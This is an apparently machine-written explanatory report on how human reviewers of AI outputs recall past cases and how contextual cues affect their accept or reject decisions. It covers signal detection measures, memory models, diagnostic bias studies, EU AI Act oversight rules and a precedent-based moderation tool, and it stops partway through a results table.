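# How human reviewers of AI outputs recall past cases, and how cues affect their decisions

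## What reviewers of AI outputs do and how memory enters their decisions

Human reviewers of AI outputs accept, correct or reject what an AI system has produced, either before or after the output takes effect. The output may be a label, a diagnosis, a grade, a moderation decision, a draft or an action by a software agent. A case is one output together with the facts the reviewer sees when deciding on it. Reviewers usually work through many similar cases, and their written guidelines do not settle all of them. An earlier case and its decision can then serve as a precedent for the new one, much as an earlier judgment guides a court. The reviewer may remember the precedent (a recalled precedent), or the review tool may show it on the screen (a supplied precedent).

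Researchers and regulators treat the review of AI outputs as part of human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. In their account, the least demanding form is taking over when the system fails, detecting errors is more demanding, and the most demanding form is person and system together outperforming either one alone. Review is mostly error detection. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), considers oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so a reviewer who approves everything would not meet its standard.

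### Four review jobs

People who rate answers to train a language model read a prompt and one or more of the model's answers, then score the answers or pick the better one. The developer uses many ratings to adjust the model, so a single rating changes nothing that the rater can see. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of people in a similar position. Eight tutors on a university statistics course spent three months reading anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers used that feedback once, to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors found the work repetitive, and two of them suggested grouping chats so that they would not have to write the same comment repeatedly.

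Content moderators review posts, images or videos that a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) has flagged as likely violations of a platform's rules. The AI output is the flag, not the post, so rejecting it means leaving the post up. Posts that the classifier wrongly let through never reach this review queue.

A clinician checking a diagnosis or a teacher checking a grade has the scan or the student's essay and could in principle do the whole task unaided. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews this output, interprets the images and decides what to do, often under time pressure. A senior radiologist may audit those decisions later.

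The newest of these jobs is approving the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. When the agent asks to run a command, send an email or make a payment, the reviewer allows or refuses the action. The reviewer may see only a short description of the action, and has to decide how much of the agent's earlier work to open. Requests come often and most are harmless. Faas and colleagues argue that requiring a person to approve every output provides no oversight if approval becomes routine.

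### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the CT tool has highlighted a bright spot on a scan and given it a 62% probability of being a bleed. The radiologist reads the facts of the case, which are the images, the patient's age and the reason for the scan. The highlight and the score, also on the screen, are contextual cues, meaning information in the review setting other than those facts. Other contextual cues include a label showing where an output came from, a warning, and the previous case. The highlight draws the radiologist's eye to one region and away from the rest before any reasoning begins.

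The radiologist quickly forms an impression that the spot is blood, or that it is a calcium deposit, which also shows up bright and is usually harmless. The radiologist then remembers a similar case, perhaps one from last month in which the tool flagged a spot in the same place and it turned out to be calcium. The new spot's position and shape, which are both relevant, may have prompted that memory. But the 62% score, or being at the end of a night shift again, may equally have prompted it, and the radiologist may have no way of telling which did.

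Next, the reviewer applies the rule. If the hospital's protocol sends every suspected bleed to a second reader, someone still has to judge whether this spot counts as suspected, and they tend to rely on memory of how colleagues treated earlier spots. Finally, the radiologist accepts or rejects the flag. How much doubt it takes to reject the flag will depend on how serious a mistake would be, and possibly also on how the last few flags turned out.

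This sequence is a simplification, since experienced reviewers combine or skip steps, and a remembered case can shape the first impression as well as follow it. But the sequence shows why the cause of an inconsistent decision is hard to identify from outside. One tutor in the statistics course noticed seeing something as a problem in one chat and then seeing "it as the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues did not measure memory, so the tutor may have forgotten the first chat while judging the second, or may have remembered it and applied a different standard. Other tutors complained that nobody had told them what the assistant was supposed to do, which would produce the same inconsistency without any failure of memory.

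### Memory and retrieval cues

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory, two of which matter for review. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, a textbook module, describes episodic memory as remembering episodes of one's life and semantic memory as general knowledge of facts about the world. The radiologist uses episodic memory to recall last month's patient and semantic memory to know that calcium looks bright on a CT scan. A recalled precedent is, strictly, an episodic memory, because it consists of a particular case and what somebody decided about it. Reviewers also remember generalisations such as "we always let these through", which are harder to check because the reviewer may no longer be able to name a case behind them.

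To remember an episode, a person must encode the information (perceive it and relate it to what they already know), store it, and later retrieve it. Any of these processes can fail. For example, a moderator who rushed through a post may have encoded almost nothing about it, and a reminder can't help them recall details they never stored.

Recall and recognition are two forms of retrieval. In recall, a person produces something that is not in front of them, either freely or with the help of a hint. In recognition, they see an item and judge whether they have met it before. *Retrieval Processes*, a book chapter, discusses two proposed bases for recognition, which are familiarity, a bare sense of having met something, and recollection, which brings back the occasion. A reviewer can easily have familiarity without recollection, and feel sure that a similar case has come up before without remembering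 what the decision was.

A retrieval cue is anything present at the moment of decision that brings a stored memory to mind. The textbook chapter *7.7 Memory Processes* states that recall improves as the link between cue and word gets stronger. Thomson and Tulving (1970) tested this idea in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, using lists of 24 words. Students studied each word next to a weakly related one, such as BLACK next to "train". At the test, some students saw the same weak cue again, some saw a strong associate that had not been on the list, such as "white", and others saw no cue.

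The first experiment, with 180 students in 12 groups, had mixed results. Among students who had studied the words with weak cues, those who saw the same cues again recalled 15.7 words on average, those who saw strong new cues recalled 13.9, and those who saw no cues recalled 10.7. The strong new cues had still helped. Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues while studying. In a second experiment, they gave students two practice lists on which the study cues always returned at the test, so that paying attention to them helped. Those students recalled 18.3 words per list. On a later list, the researchers switched the cues without notice. Students given strong new cues then recalled 5.4 or 5.5 words, no better than the 7.1 recalled by students given no cues. For example, "white" did not help students recall BLACK if they had stored it together with "train".

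This result supports the encoding specificity principle, the idea that a cue works to the extent that it matches what the person stored. The principle is usually credited to a 1973 paper by Tulving and Thomson. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Thomson (1984) recalled designing the experiments hoping to prove Tulving wrong.

The students remembered single words for a few minutes, whereas reviewers see detailed cases over weeks, and each case offers dozens of possible cues. The recall figures will not carry over to review, but the principle probably will, at least in direction. If a moderator left up a post containing a slur because the post was satire, the moderator most likely remembered it as a satire case. A later post with the same slur and no satire may then fail to bring the first one to mind, although a keyword search of past decisions would find it at once. A harmless joke in a similar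 format may bring the first post to mind when it has no bearing on the decision. Memory researchers have a formula for which of several stored cases is recalled.

### Telling ability apart from leniency

Contextual cues can also change a decision without reminding the reviewer of anything. A warning may make a reviewer more willing to reject outputs without making them better at spotting faults. Researchers separate these effects using signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no detection tasks that measures the ability to spot faults and the readiness to reject as two separate numbers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

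Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones, whatever the general readiness to reject. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting. Both come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

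d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% gives a z of 0, 80% gives about 0.84, and 20% gives about −0.84. The picture behind the formulas is two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one showing how suspicious sound outputs look to the reviewer and the other how suspicious faulty ones look. The distance between their peaks is d′. The reviewer draws a line somewhere and rejects everything beyond it, and c is the position of that line relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

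Suppose two reviewers each see 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs. Reviewer A rejects 80 of the faulty outputs and 20 of the sound ones, while Reviewer B rejects 60 faulty and 8 sound outputs.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| c | 0 | 0.58 |
| Correct decisions if half the outputs are faulty | 80% | 76% |
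| Correct decisions if 5% are faulty | 80% | 90% |

A and B are practically equal at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. B misses twice as many faults only because B needs more evidence before rejecting an output, so a manager who looked only at misses would be misled into sending B for retraining. Accuracy would also mislead the manager, because the ranking depends on how common faults are. A scores higher when half the outputs are faulty, and B scores much higher when one in twenty is.

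Leniency is not necessarily a mistake, and an auditor cannot call a reviewer too lenient without first deciding how much each kind of error matters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a detection task. Its rule for the best threshold multiplies the ratio of sound to faulty outputs by the ratio of what is at stake in judging each kind correctly. With nine sound outputs for every faulty one and equal stakes, a reviewer with A's discrimination does best at a c of about 1.3, and will then catch only about a third of the faults. If missing a fault matters nine times as much as a needless rejection, the two ratios cancel and the best c is 0.

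The formulas work only for cases whose correct decision is already known. They also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also describes, adds one half to the count and one to the total. A reviewer who catches ten faults out of ten then gets a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 0.95.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in the UK judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ reliably in overall accuracy or in d′, but those who saw recommendations had a criterion, c, between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than people working without AI, so they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. The experiment is good evidence that advice on the screen can move a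 criterion. However, the participants were solving puzzles and had no output to accept or reject, so it is weak evidence about how large the shift would be in a real review queue.

The sign of c also doesn't mean the same thing in every study. Benk and Miller counted detecting a theme as a "hit". In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), whose overseers were language models, a hit is rejecting an error, so a higher c means a more lenient overseer, as it does for A and B above. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the direction is reversed, and a negative c means a person tends to accept the AI's recommendations.

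### Automation bias and the law

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it oneself. It can lead a reviewer to act on wrong advice or to miss something the system did not flag, such as a bleed outside the highlighted region. It can affect either of the two measures. A reviewer who trusts the system may still look properly but demand more evidence before overruling it, which raises c. Or the reviewer may stop looking, which lowers d′. A reviewer who rejects one output in ten more or less at random has a d′ of 0, and asking that reviewer to be stricter would only produce more random rejections.

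Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output too readily. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, the law also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

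Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

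Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. Article 14 requires providers to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of this bias, but deployers largely control the review queue, the guidelines and the time allowed per case. The article also doesn't specify what share of faulty outputs reviewers must catch.

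## How past cases come to mind during a review

When the guidelines do not settle a case, reviewers tend to rely on earlier cases, but they recall only some of them. Psychologists have mathematical models of which past examples a person recalls and how much each one affects their judgement. The evidence for these models comes mostly from students, online workers and doctors, not from people reviewing AI outputs, but a review manager can still use the models to work out which mistakes to look for.

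### Judging by stored examples

In an exemplar model, people remember individual examples and categorise a new item by comparing it with all of them. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an influential version in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky generalised it in the 1980s. The main alternative is the prototype model, in which people store only an average or ideal member of each category. The two models differ most in how they handle exceptions. A moderator who remembered individual posts could recall that a satirical one had stayed up, even though it resembled the typical hateful post, and so avoid removing similar satire.

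Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, set out the exemplar model in three steps. The distance d between a new item and a stored example is the sum of their differences, with more weight on the features that the person attends to. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

s = e^(−c·d)

where c is how sharply the person tells examples apart. Finally, the probability of putting the item in category A is its total similarity to the stored A examples, divided by its total similarity to all the examples. The exponential gives the closest examples most of the influence. As *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* points out, an example one feature away counts more than twice as much as an example two features away. If each differing feature adds 1 to c·d, the similarities are 0.37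 and 0.14.

The basic model leaves out time, so an example from last year counts as much as one from this morning. Hutchinson and colleagues added forgetting and tested the revised model on an earlier experiment by Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang. Participants in that experiment had sorted 14 nonsense words into two categories over 616 trials, and each category contained one word that looked as if it belonged to the other. Accuracy rose with practice when all the words kept appearing equally often, but fell when each word appeared in a burst and then became rarer.

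Devraj and colleagues concluded that people switch to prototypes once old examples stop being useful. Hutchinson and colleagues reproduced both patterns with a single exemplar model in which memories fade at the same rate throughout. A model that mixes prototypes and examples fitted the data equally well, but they preferred the forgetting model because it is simpler and agrees better with earlier findings. The experiment can't show which kind of memory people used. Whichever it was, people got worse at the exceptions as the gaps grew longer, which suggests that reviewers may do worse on any type of case they see only twice a year.

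### The instance-based equations

Cleotilde Gonzalez, Javier Lerch and Christian Lebiere introduced instance-based learning theory in 2003 and included forgetting from the start. They developed it using a simulated water purification plant, where people had to allocate limited resources under time pressure. An instance is a remembered situation together with the decision and its outcome. *AIBL* (2026) describes a cycle in which a person compares the current situation with stored instances, retrieves relevant ones, blends their outcomes into an expectation, and updates memory after seeing what happened.

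Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2021), in *SpeedyIBL*, give the current equations. Each instance has an activation, A, which is how readily it comes to mind. Slightly simplified,

A = ln(Σ t^(−d)) − M + ε

The first term reflects how recently and how often the person has met the instance. The sum has one item for each encounter, and t is the time since that encounter. The decay parameter d (not the distance d of the exemplar model) sets how fast memories fade. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, set d to 0.5, the usual default, which has worked across many applications.

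M is the penalty for mismatch between the stored situation and the current one. In the version used in *Modeling Attention during Dimensional Shifts with Counterfactual and Delayed Feedback* (2025), each feature contributes its attention weight multiplied by one minus its similarity, so a perfect match adds no penalty. The last term, ε, is random noise, which is included because a case may come to mind one day and not the next.

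The probability of retrieving instance i depends on how active it is compared with the others:

P_i = e^(A_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(A_j/τ)

The temperature τ controls how closely retrieval follows activation. When τ is close to 0, the most active instance nearly always wins, and when τ is large, all of them have similar chances. The blended judgement is then

V = Σ P_i × x_i

where x_i is the outcome stored with instance i. In the full theory, the person works out a separate V for each option and picks the option with the highest. Reviewers often never learn whether a decision was right, so a simpler adaptation seems reasonable for review. Set x to 1 for a remembered approval and 0 for a remembered rejection, and pool them. V is then the share of the remembered weight that favours approval.

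Suppose a reviewer remembers three similar cases: approvals from 1 and 4 cases ago, and a rejection from 25 cases ago. With a decay of 0.5, a temperature of 1 and no noise, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the weight of each case is one divided by the square root of its age in cases. A mismatch penalty of 2 multiplies a weight by e^(−2), or about 0.14.

| Remembered case | Cases ago | Weight if all three match | Weight if both approvals mismatch by 2 |
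|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Approval | 4 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Rejection | 25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share favouring approval | | 88% | 50% |

The reviewer leans heavily towards approval in the first situation and is undecided in the second, although the old rejection is the only precedent that really fits. An old case can also regain weight if the reviewer thinks about it often. If the reviewer had thought about the rejection again 16 and 9 cases ago, its weight would rise from 0.20 to 0.78, and approval would have 66% of the total weight instead of 88%.

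These figures depend on the settings. At a temperature of 0.5, retrieval is less random, and both recency and poor fit affect the reviewer more. Approval then has 97% of the weight when everything matches but only 36% when the approvals mismatch. The advantage of recent cases also shrinks with time. After another hundred unrelated cases, the three memories are 101, 104 and 125 cases old and have almost equal weights. Approval then has 69% of the weight, close to the two-thirds a simple count would give.

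### Expert recognition and availability

Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model grew out of 1980s studies of fire commanders. In the model, an experienced person recognises a situation as one of a familiar kind, and a workable course of action comes to mind with that recognition. The person may check it by imagining how it would turn out, but doesn't compare a list of options. *Cognitive Robustness in Dermatopathology* (Müller, 2025) applies the model to pathologists who diagnose skin samples. Experienced pathologists often grasp the pattern in a complex sample at a glance and notice early what deviates from it.

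Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the errors people make when they judge how common something is by "the ease with which instances come to mind". They called this availability. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency physicians, gives the example of a doctor who attends many heart attacks and mistakes a torn aorta for another heart attack. A doctor who once missed a torn aorta, with dramatic consequences, may instead mistake a heart attack for a torn aorta.

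Klein's experts and the doctor in the torn-aorta case both act on what comes to mind first. Whether that works depends on whether the remembered case resembles the new one in the ways that matter, and on whether the earlier decision was right. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the fire is spreading, but a moderator who wrongly leaves a post up may never learn of the mistake and will remember the decision as an ordinary approval. Each time the moderator relies on that decision, it becomes easier to recall, even though nobody has checked it. This is a reason to trust quick recognition less in review than in firefighting, even among people with years of experience.

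### Recent, vivid and look-alike cases

Managers can expect recent cases to influence reviewers too much, since a case from an hour ago is rarely a better guide than one from last month. In the worked example, the approval from one case ago has five times the weight of the rejection only because it is more recent. Researchers have directly measured the influence of the immediately preceding case, and the order of the queue affects that influence.

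The equations have no term for vividness. A vivid case could still gain weight if people retell it and think about it more often, because each occasion adds to the sum. This is a plausible link between availability and instance-based learning, but there is little evidence that vividness affects professional decisions. The review of emergency physicians found only two studies that reported on availability bias, and in one of them it was less common than the other three biases examined.

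*'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports a better test of surface likeness, an experiment with 91 internal medicine residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil. The residents first spent up to two hours on written cases involving either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, listing the findings that distinguish one disease from another and comparing their lists with experts' lists. A week later, they read several cases with a diagnosis attached and rated how likely each diagnosis was to be correct. One of those cases was either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. The residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled each disease, but all six patients had something else.

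This set-up is unusually relevant because rating somebody else's diagnosis is close to what a reviewer of AI outputs does. The accuracy scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from regrouping the published averages by which diseases each resident had practised.

| | Had just seen a look-alike case | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Had practised that group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had not practised it | 0.24 | 0.36 |

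On diseases that the residents had not practised, accuracy was a third lower after a look-alike case. On those they had practised, it was almost the same either way. Mamede and colleagues emphasise a larger drop in accuracy, from 0.41 to 0.24, but the 0.41 comes from practised diseases, so that comparison mixes the effects of practice and the look-alike. Residents also named the wrong, recently seen disease more often when they had seen the look-alike without practising, 0.60 times per three cases, against 0.30 times when they had practised. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the effect of the look-alike averaged over all residents was not statistically significant. Nor was the difference between its effects on practised and unpractised diseases, so the experiment does not firmly establish that practice protects against look-alikes. However, among residents who had just seen a look-alike,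 those who had practised the diseases were significantly more accurate. Teaching reviewers which features separate two confusable kinds of case would therefore probably help more than warning them about bias, which earlier studies had found makes doctors more aware of biases without reducing their errors.

In terms of the equations, the practice may have raised the mismatch penalty on the features that matter. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, people without medical training rated how similar skin lesions looked before and after learning to sort them, and their ratings changed, which fits this interpretation.

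Similar past cases can also improve decisions. In *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders better when they had already seen a similar case in the same context. A dissimilar case of the same disorder helped less, so the gain did not come just from having the disorder in mind. The gain was still present after two weeks. Unlike in the Brazilian experiment, the similar case here had the right answer. Remembering individual cases helps reviewers when similar cases usually deserve the same decision, but hurts in the parts of a policy where small differences change the outcome.

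A remembered case may change what the reviewer sees. Norman and Brooks report that readers noticed about 50% more features on an X-ray film when it came with a standard history suggesting disease, whether the film was normal or abnormal. The history was a contextual cue, not a memory, but a recalled precedent could plausibly have the same effect. The reviewer would then find more support for the precedent in the case than is there.

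### Too many similar precedents

The probabilities in the second equation must add up to 1, so making one memory more likely to be retrieved makes others less likely. Suppose a moderator has removed nine posts containing a certain slur and left up one that quoted the slur to criticise it. If all ten memories are equally old and match a new post equally well, the exception has only a 10% chance of being retrieved. If the moderator notices that the new post is also a quotation, and this mismatch gives each of the nine removals a penalty of 2, the chance rises to 45%. A penalty of 3 raises it to 69%. A reviewer can therefore know the exception well and still fail to think of it. More practice on routine cases makes this worse unless it also teaches the reviewer to notice what distinguishes the exception.

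This crowding follows from the formula. The accuracy on exception words in the Devraj experiment supports it only indirectly, because delay made the exceptions harder there. None of these experiments varied how many similar precedents a professional reviewer had stored. The same logic would make experienced reviewers disagree in ways that are hard to predict, since each has worked through different cases. Norman and Brooks found that skin specialists could predict only 11% to 60% of their colleagues' errors. This is consistent with the idea, though differences in training or eyesight could produce the same result.

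### Decisions from before a policy change

When a policy changes, reviewers' memories adjust more slowly than the guidelines. If a reviewer has decided 100 similar cases under the old policy, each remembered once, and the settings are the same as before, the new decisions have only about 26% of the weight after 10 cases under the new policy. They reach half after about 39 cases, which could take months for a rare type of case.

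A faster decay would help. With a decay of 1 instead of 0.5, the first 10 new decisions would already have 55% of the weight. Clearly marking which policy each case came under would also help. If the reviewer stores the marker as a feature of the case, and old cases therefore get a mismatch penalty of 2, the first 10 new decisions would have 72% of the weight. Renaming a category when its definition changes might work as such a marker, although no experiment described here tests this.

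Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) provide the nearest evidence in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*. They recruited 525 online workers to choose 100 times between two unlabelled buttons. One always gave 250 points, and the other gave either 500 points or nothing. The chance of getting the 500 points rose steadily from 1% to 100% for some participants and fell from 100% to 1% for others. The better choice therefore switched halfway through, and nobody told the participants.

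People adapted more slowly when the risky button was improving than when it was getting worse. Participants who saw what both buttons would have paid picked the better one 52% of the time in the second half when the risky button was improving, and 64% when it was getting worse. For participants who saw only the result of their own choice, the figures were 44% and 67%. If the same holds in review, people will be slower to start approving something that has become acceptable than to stop approving something that no longer is.

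When Konstantinidis and colleagues fitted the instance-based model to each person, those who adapted well had higher decay, meaning that they relied more on recent outcomes. Typical decay varied widely between conditions, from 0.24 where nothing changed to 1.39 in one of the groups with a worsening button, so the default of 0.5 is a rough guide at best. This suggests that relying on recent outcomes misleads a reviewer while the rules are stable but helps after they change. Konstantinidis and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which groups outperformed the average individual under stable conditions but adapted less well after a sudden change, possibly because groups remember more. A close-knit review team that is used to letting certain outputs through may also adapt less well when the rules change.

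The participants had to infer a gradual change from the money they won and lost, whereas reviewers are usually told about a change but seldom see the outcomes of their decisions. Being told should help, since participants who noticed the change chose better, though they may simply have been paying more attention throughout. Reviewers' decisions should suffer, however, from the lack of outcomes. It would be unwise to assume that the effect is the same size for reviewers, and safer to check their decisions more closely for the first few dozen cases after each change.

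### Do trained reviewers just apply the rules?

A head of moderation could reasonably object that reviewers are trained to apply written rules, and that in a well-run queue nobody decides a case by asking what it reminds them of. A study by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman gives this objection some support. It compared how medical trainees use rules and similarity, and found that residents did better when they worked analytically through the features of a case. Students who had not yet begun clinical training gained more from relying on similarity, especially on atypical cases. Only 12 students took part, so the study is a weak basis for designing training, but its results are what one would expect if rules become more useful as people learn to recognise the features the rules refer to.

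People go on using examples even when they have a rule that always gives the right answer. Brumby and Hahn describe experiments by Hahn and others in which participants learned such a rule, for instance that an item "is an A if it has an upside-down triangle at the sides" and meets two further conditions. They then saw 12 examples that fitted the rule, three times each, and classified 96 new items. Half of these resembled the examples in ways that didn't matter to the rule. Participants made errors on only 5% to 9% of items, so they were applying the rule. Yet they were faster to accept an item that fitted the rule if it also looked like one of the examples.

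Brumby and Hahn tried to reproduce this with a computer model that could use either the rule or the examples on each trial. Given feedback on its errors, the model learned to stop using the examples, because they were useless for the task. People given feedback made fewer errors, but the influence of the examples on their speed grew. So the influence is apparently not a strategy that people drop when it stops helping. The low error rate is reassuring for review, but the rule in these experiments was about shapes and needed no interpretation. Terms such as "suspected bleed" or "harassment" leave much more room for a remembered example to determine whether a reviewer thinks the rule applies.

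Skin diagnosis is closer to that situation. Doctors learn the ABCD checklist for melanoma, which covers asymmetry, irregular borders, uneven colour and a diameter above six millimetres. According to *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, research suggests that such explicit rules help little and that expertise depends more on recognising patterns. Norman and Brooks estimate that similarity to a particular earlier example accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology. Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, found that the specific examples used to teach diagnostic rules had a substantial biasing effect on later accuracy. The examples in a set of guidelines may therefore work as precedents, even if the policy team didn't intend this.

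Seitz, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments*, estimated how much each person relied on similarity to learned examples and how much on a rule. They also tracked where people looked, because people retrieving a memory tend to glance at the place where they learned it, even if that place is now empty. In the main study, 48 students learned the values of four geometrical figures, each shown in its own corner of the screen, and then judged the values of 16 figures. On average, similarity had a weight of 0.40 and the rule 0.60. Two-thirds of the students relied more on the rule and one-third more on similarity. Those who relied more on similarity also looked more at the empty corners.

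When students in this study glanced at the corners, they usually looked at only one in a given trial, often the corner of the most similar figure. This fits poorly with the idea of blending, in which many cases each contribute a little. A reviewer may well be following a single precedent, in which case one bad match is enough to spoil the decision. Students who relied on similarity also underrated the most extreme figures. They rated a figure with a true value of 29 at 21.8 on average, against 25.3 for students who relied on a rule. The similarity group's judgements stayed within the range of the examples they had learned. A reviewer who goes by precedent may likewise underrate a fault that is worse than anything seen before, which is a good reason to have written rules for severe cases even if reviewers seldom need them.

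### Questioning people about what they remember

An auditor who asks a reviewer to explain an old decision is supplying retrieval cues, and so is a chatbot that helps the reviewer write the explanation. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how the style of questioning affects recall. They showed 28 people an ambiguous 36-second surveillance video of an apparent robbery. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen used the ordinary chatbot. The other 15 used one that the researchers had instructed to follow a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses, with open questions such as what colour a vehicle was, and never whether it was red. An hour later, everyone answered 50 questions about the video.

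The guided questions did not improve memory for the facts, as both groups averaged 24.2 correct answers. In the guided group, people who felt they understood the event more clearly also remembered more of it (a correlation of 0.55). Zhou and colleagues found no such link in the group with the ordinary chatbot, where those who felt they understood the event more clearly instead rated the chatbot's output as more accurate (0.66). That group also judged the intruder more harshly, with a legitimacy score of 8.2 compared with 10.0 in the guided group.

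Some of these differences may be chance, because the experiment had few participants and many possible correlations. A correlation that is significant in one small group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Everyone also used a chatbot, so we can't compare either version with remembering alone. A 2024 experiment by Chan and others, which Zhou and colleagues cite, provides stronger evidence that questioning alters memory. Witnesses questioned by a chatbot built on a language model reported more false memories than those in a control condition or a non-generative interview, and some of the errors persisted. An auditor should therefore ask for the reviewer's own account before showing or suggesting anything, and compare it with the stored record of the case even when the reviewer sounds sure.

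## Supplying past cases to reviewers

A review tool can search a case store, the record of past cases and decisions, and show the reviewer similar cases. This avoids some weaknesses of memory, since a search gives no extra weight to recent cases and can find a rare exception as easily as a routine decision. But some of the recorded decisions will be wrong, and reviewers may read the precedents and still decide as they would have without them. The most direct test of supplying precedents to human decision-makers comes from content moderation and toxicity rating.

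### How case law grounding works

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, propose that people making subjective decisions work from past cases instead of written rules, much as courts use case law. In the first step, retrieval, a tool turns the text of each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the stored cases closest to the new one. They used a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI and retrieved 15 cases at a time. Lawyers can use indexes to check, for example, whether a case comes from the right jurisdiction, but an embedding only measures how alike two descriptions are, so a person still has to judge whether the old decision is relevant.

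The reviewer does this by marking each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable. A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision in the new case. It's not applicable if a critical difference means its reasoning doesn't hold for the new case, even if the new case deserves the same outcome for another reason. The reviewer doesn't have to write a justification, which keeps the work manageable.

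The tool then adopts the most common recorded decision among the marked cases. If there is a tie, it adopts the tied decision with the closest precedent. The precedents are binding because the reviewer judges only which cases apply, and the recorded decisions determine the outcome.

For example, a moderator reviewing a comment that advertises a game server might mark five of the 15 cases as precedents. If four of those comments came down and one stayed up, the new comment comes down, even if the moderator would have kept it. When the moderator marks no case at all, the decision follows the closest retrieved case under Chen and Zhang's tie-breaking rule, although the moderator has just rejected that case as a precedent. A working review tool should probably ask the moderator to decide freely instead.

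### The human experiment

Chen and Zhang recruited 35 Reddit users through advertisements and 60 crowd workers through Prolific, an online survey platform. The Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from a community they frequented (r/Games, r/Coronavirus or r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts). The crowd workers rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group of crowd workers had only seen toxic posts, and the other had also been the target of some.

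Each participant judged ten items. Some participants saw 15 retrieved cases per item, and the others saw a list of written rules, taken from the community's published guidelines or adapted from instructions for toxicity raters. Those with cases marked which ones applied and then gave a final decision, which did not have to follow the precedents. Chen and Zhang could therefore score the same people twice, once as if the precedents were binding and once on their final decisions. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done or, for toxicity, the group's average rating rounded to a whole number.

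| Group | Binding precedents compared with rules | Free decisions compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 points (p = 0.029) | No significant difference (p = 0.266) |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 points (p = 0.045) | No significant difference (p = 0.458) |
| Had seen toxic posts | +16.7 points (p = 0.010) | No significant difference (p = 0.635) |
| Had seen them and been a target | +19.1 points (p = 0.019) | No significant difference (p = 0.360) |
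| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 points (p = 0.721) | +20.0 points (p = 0.020) |

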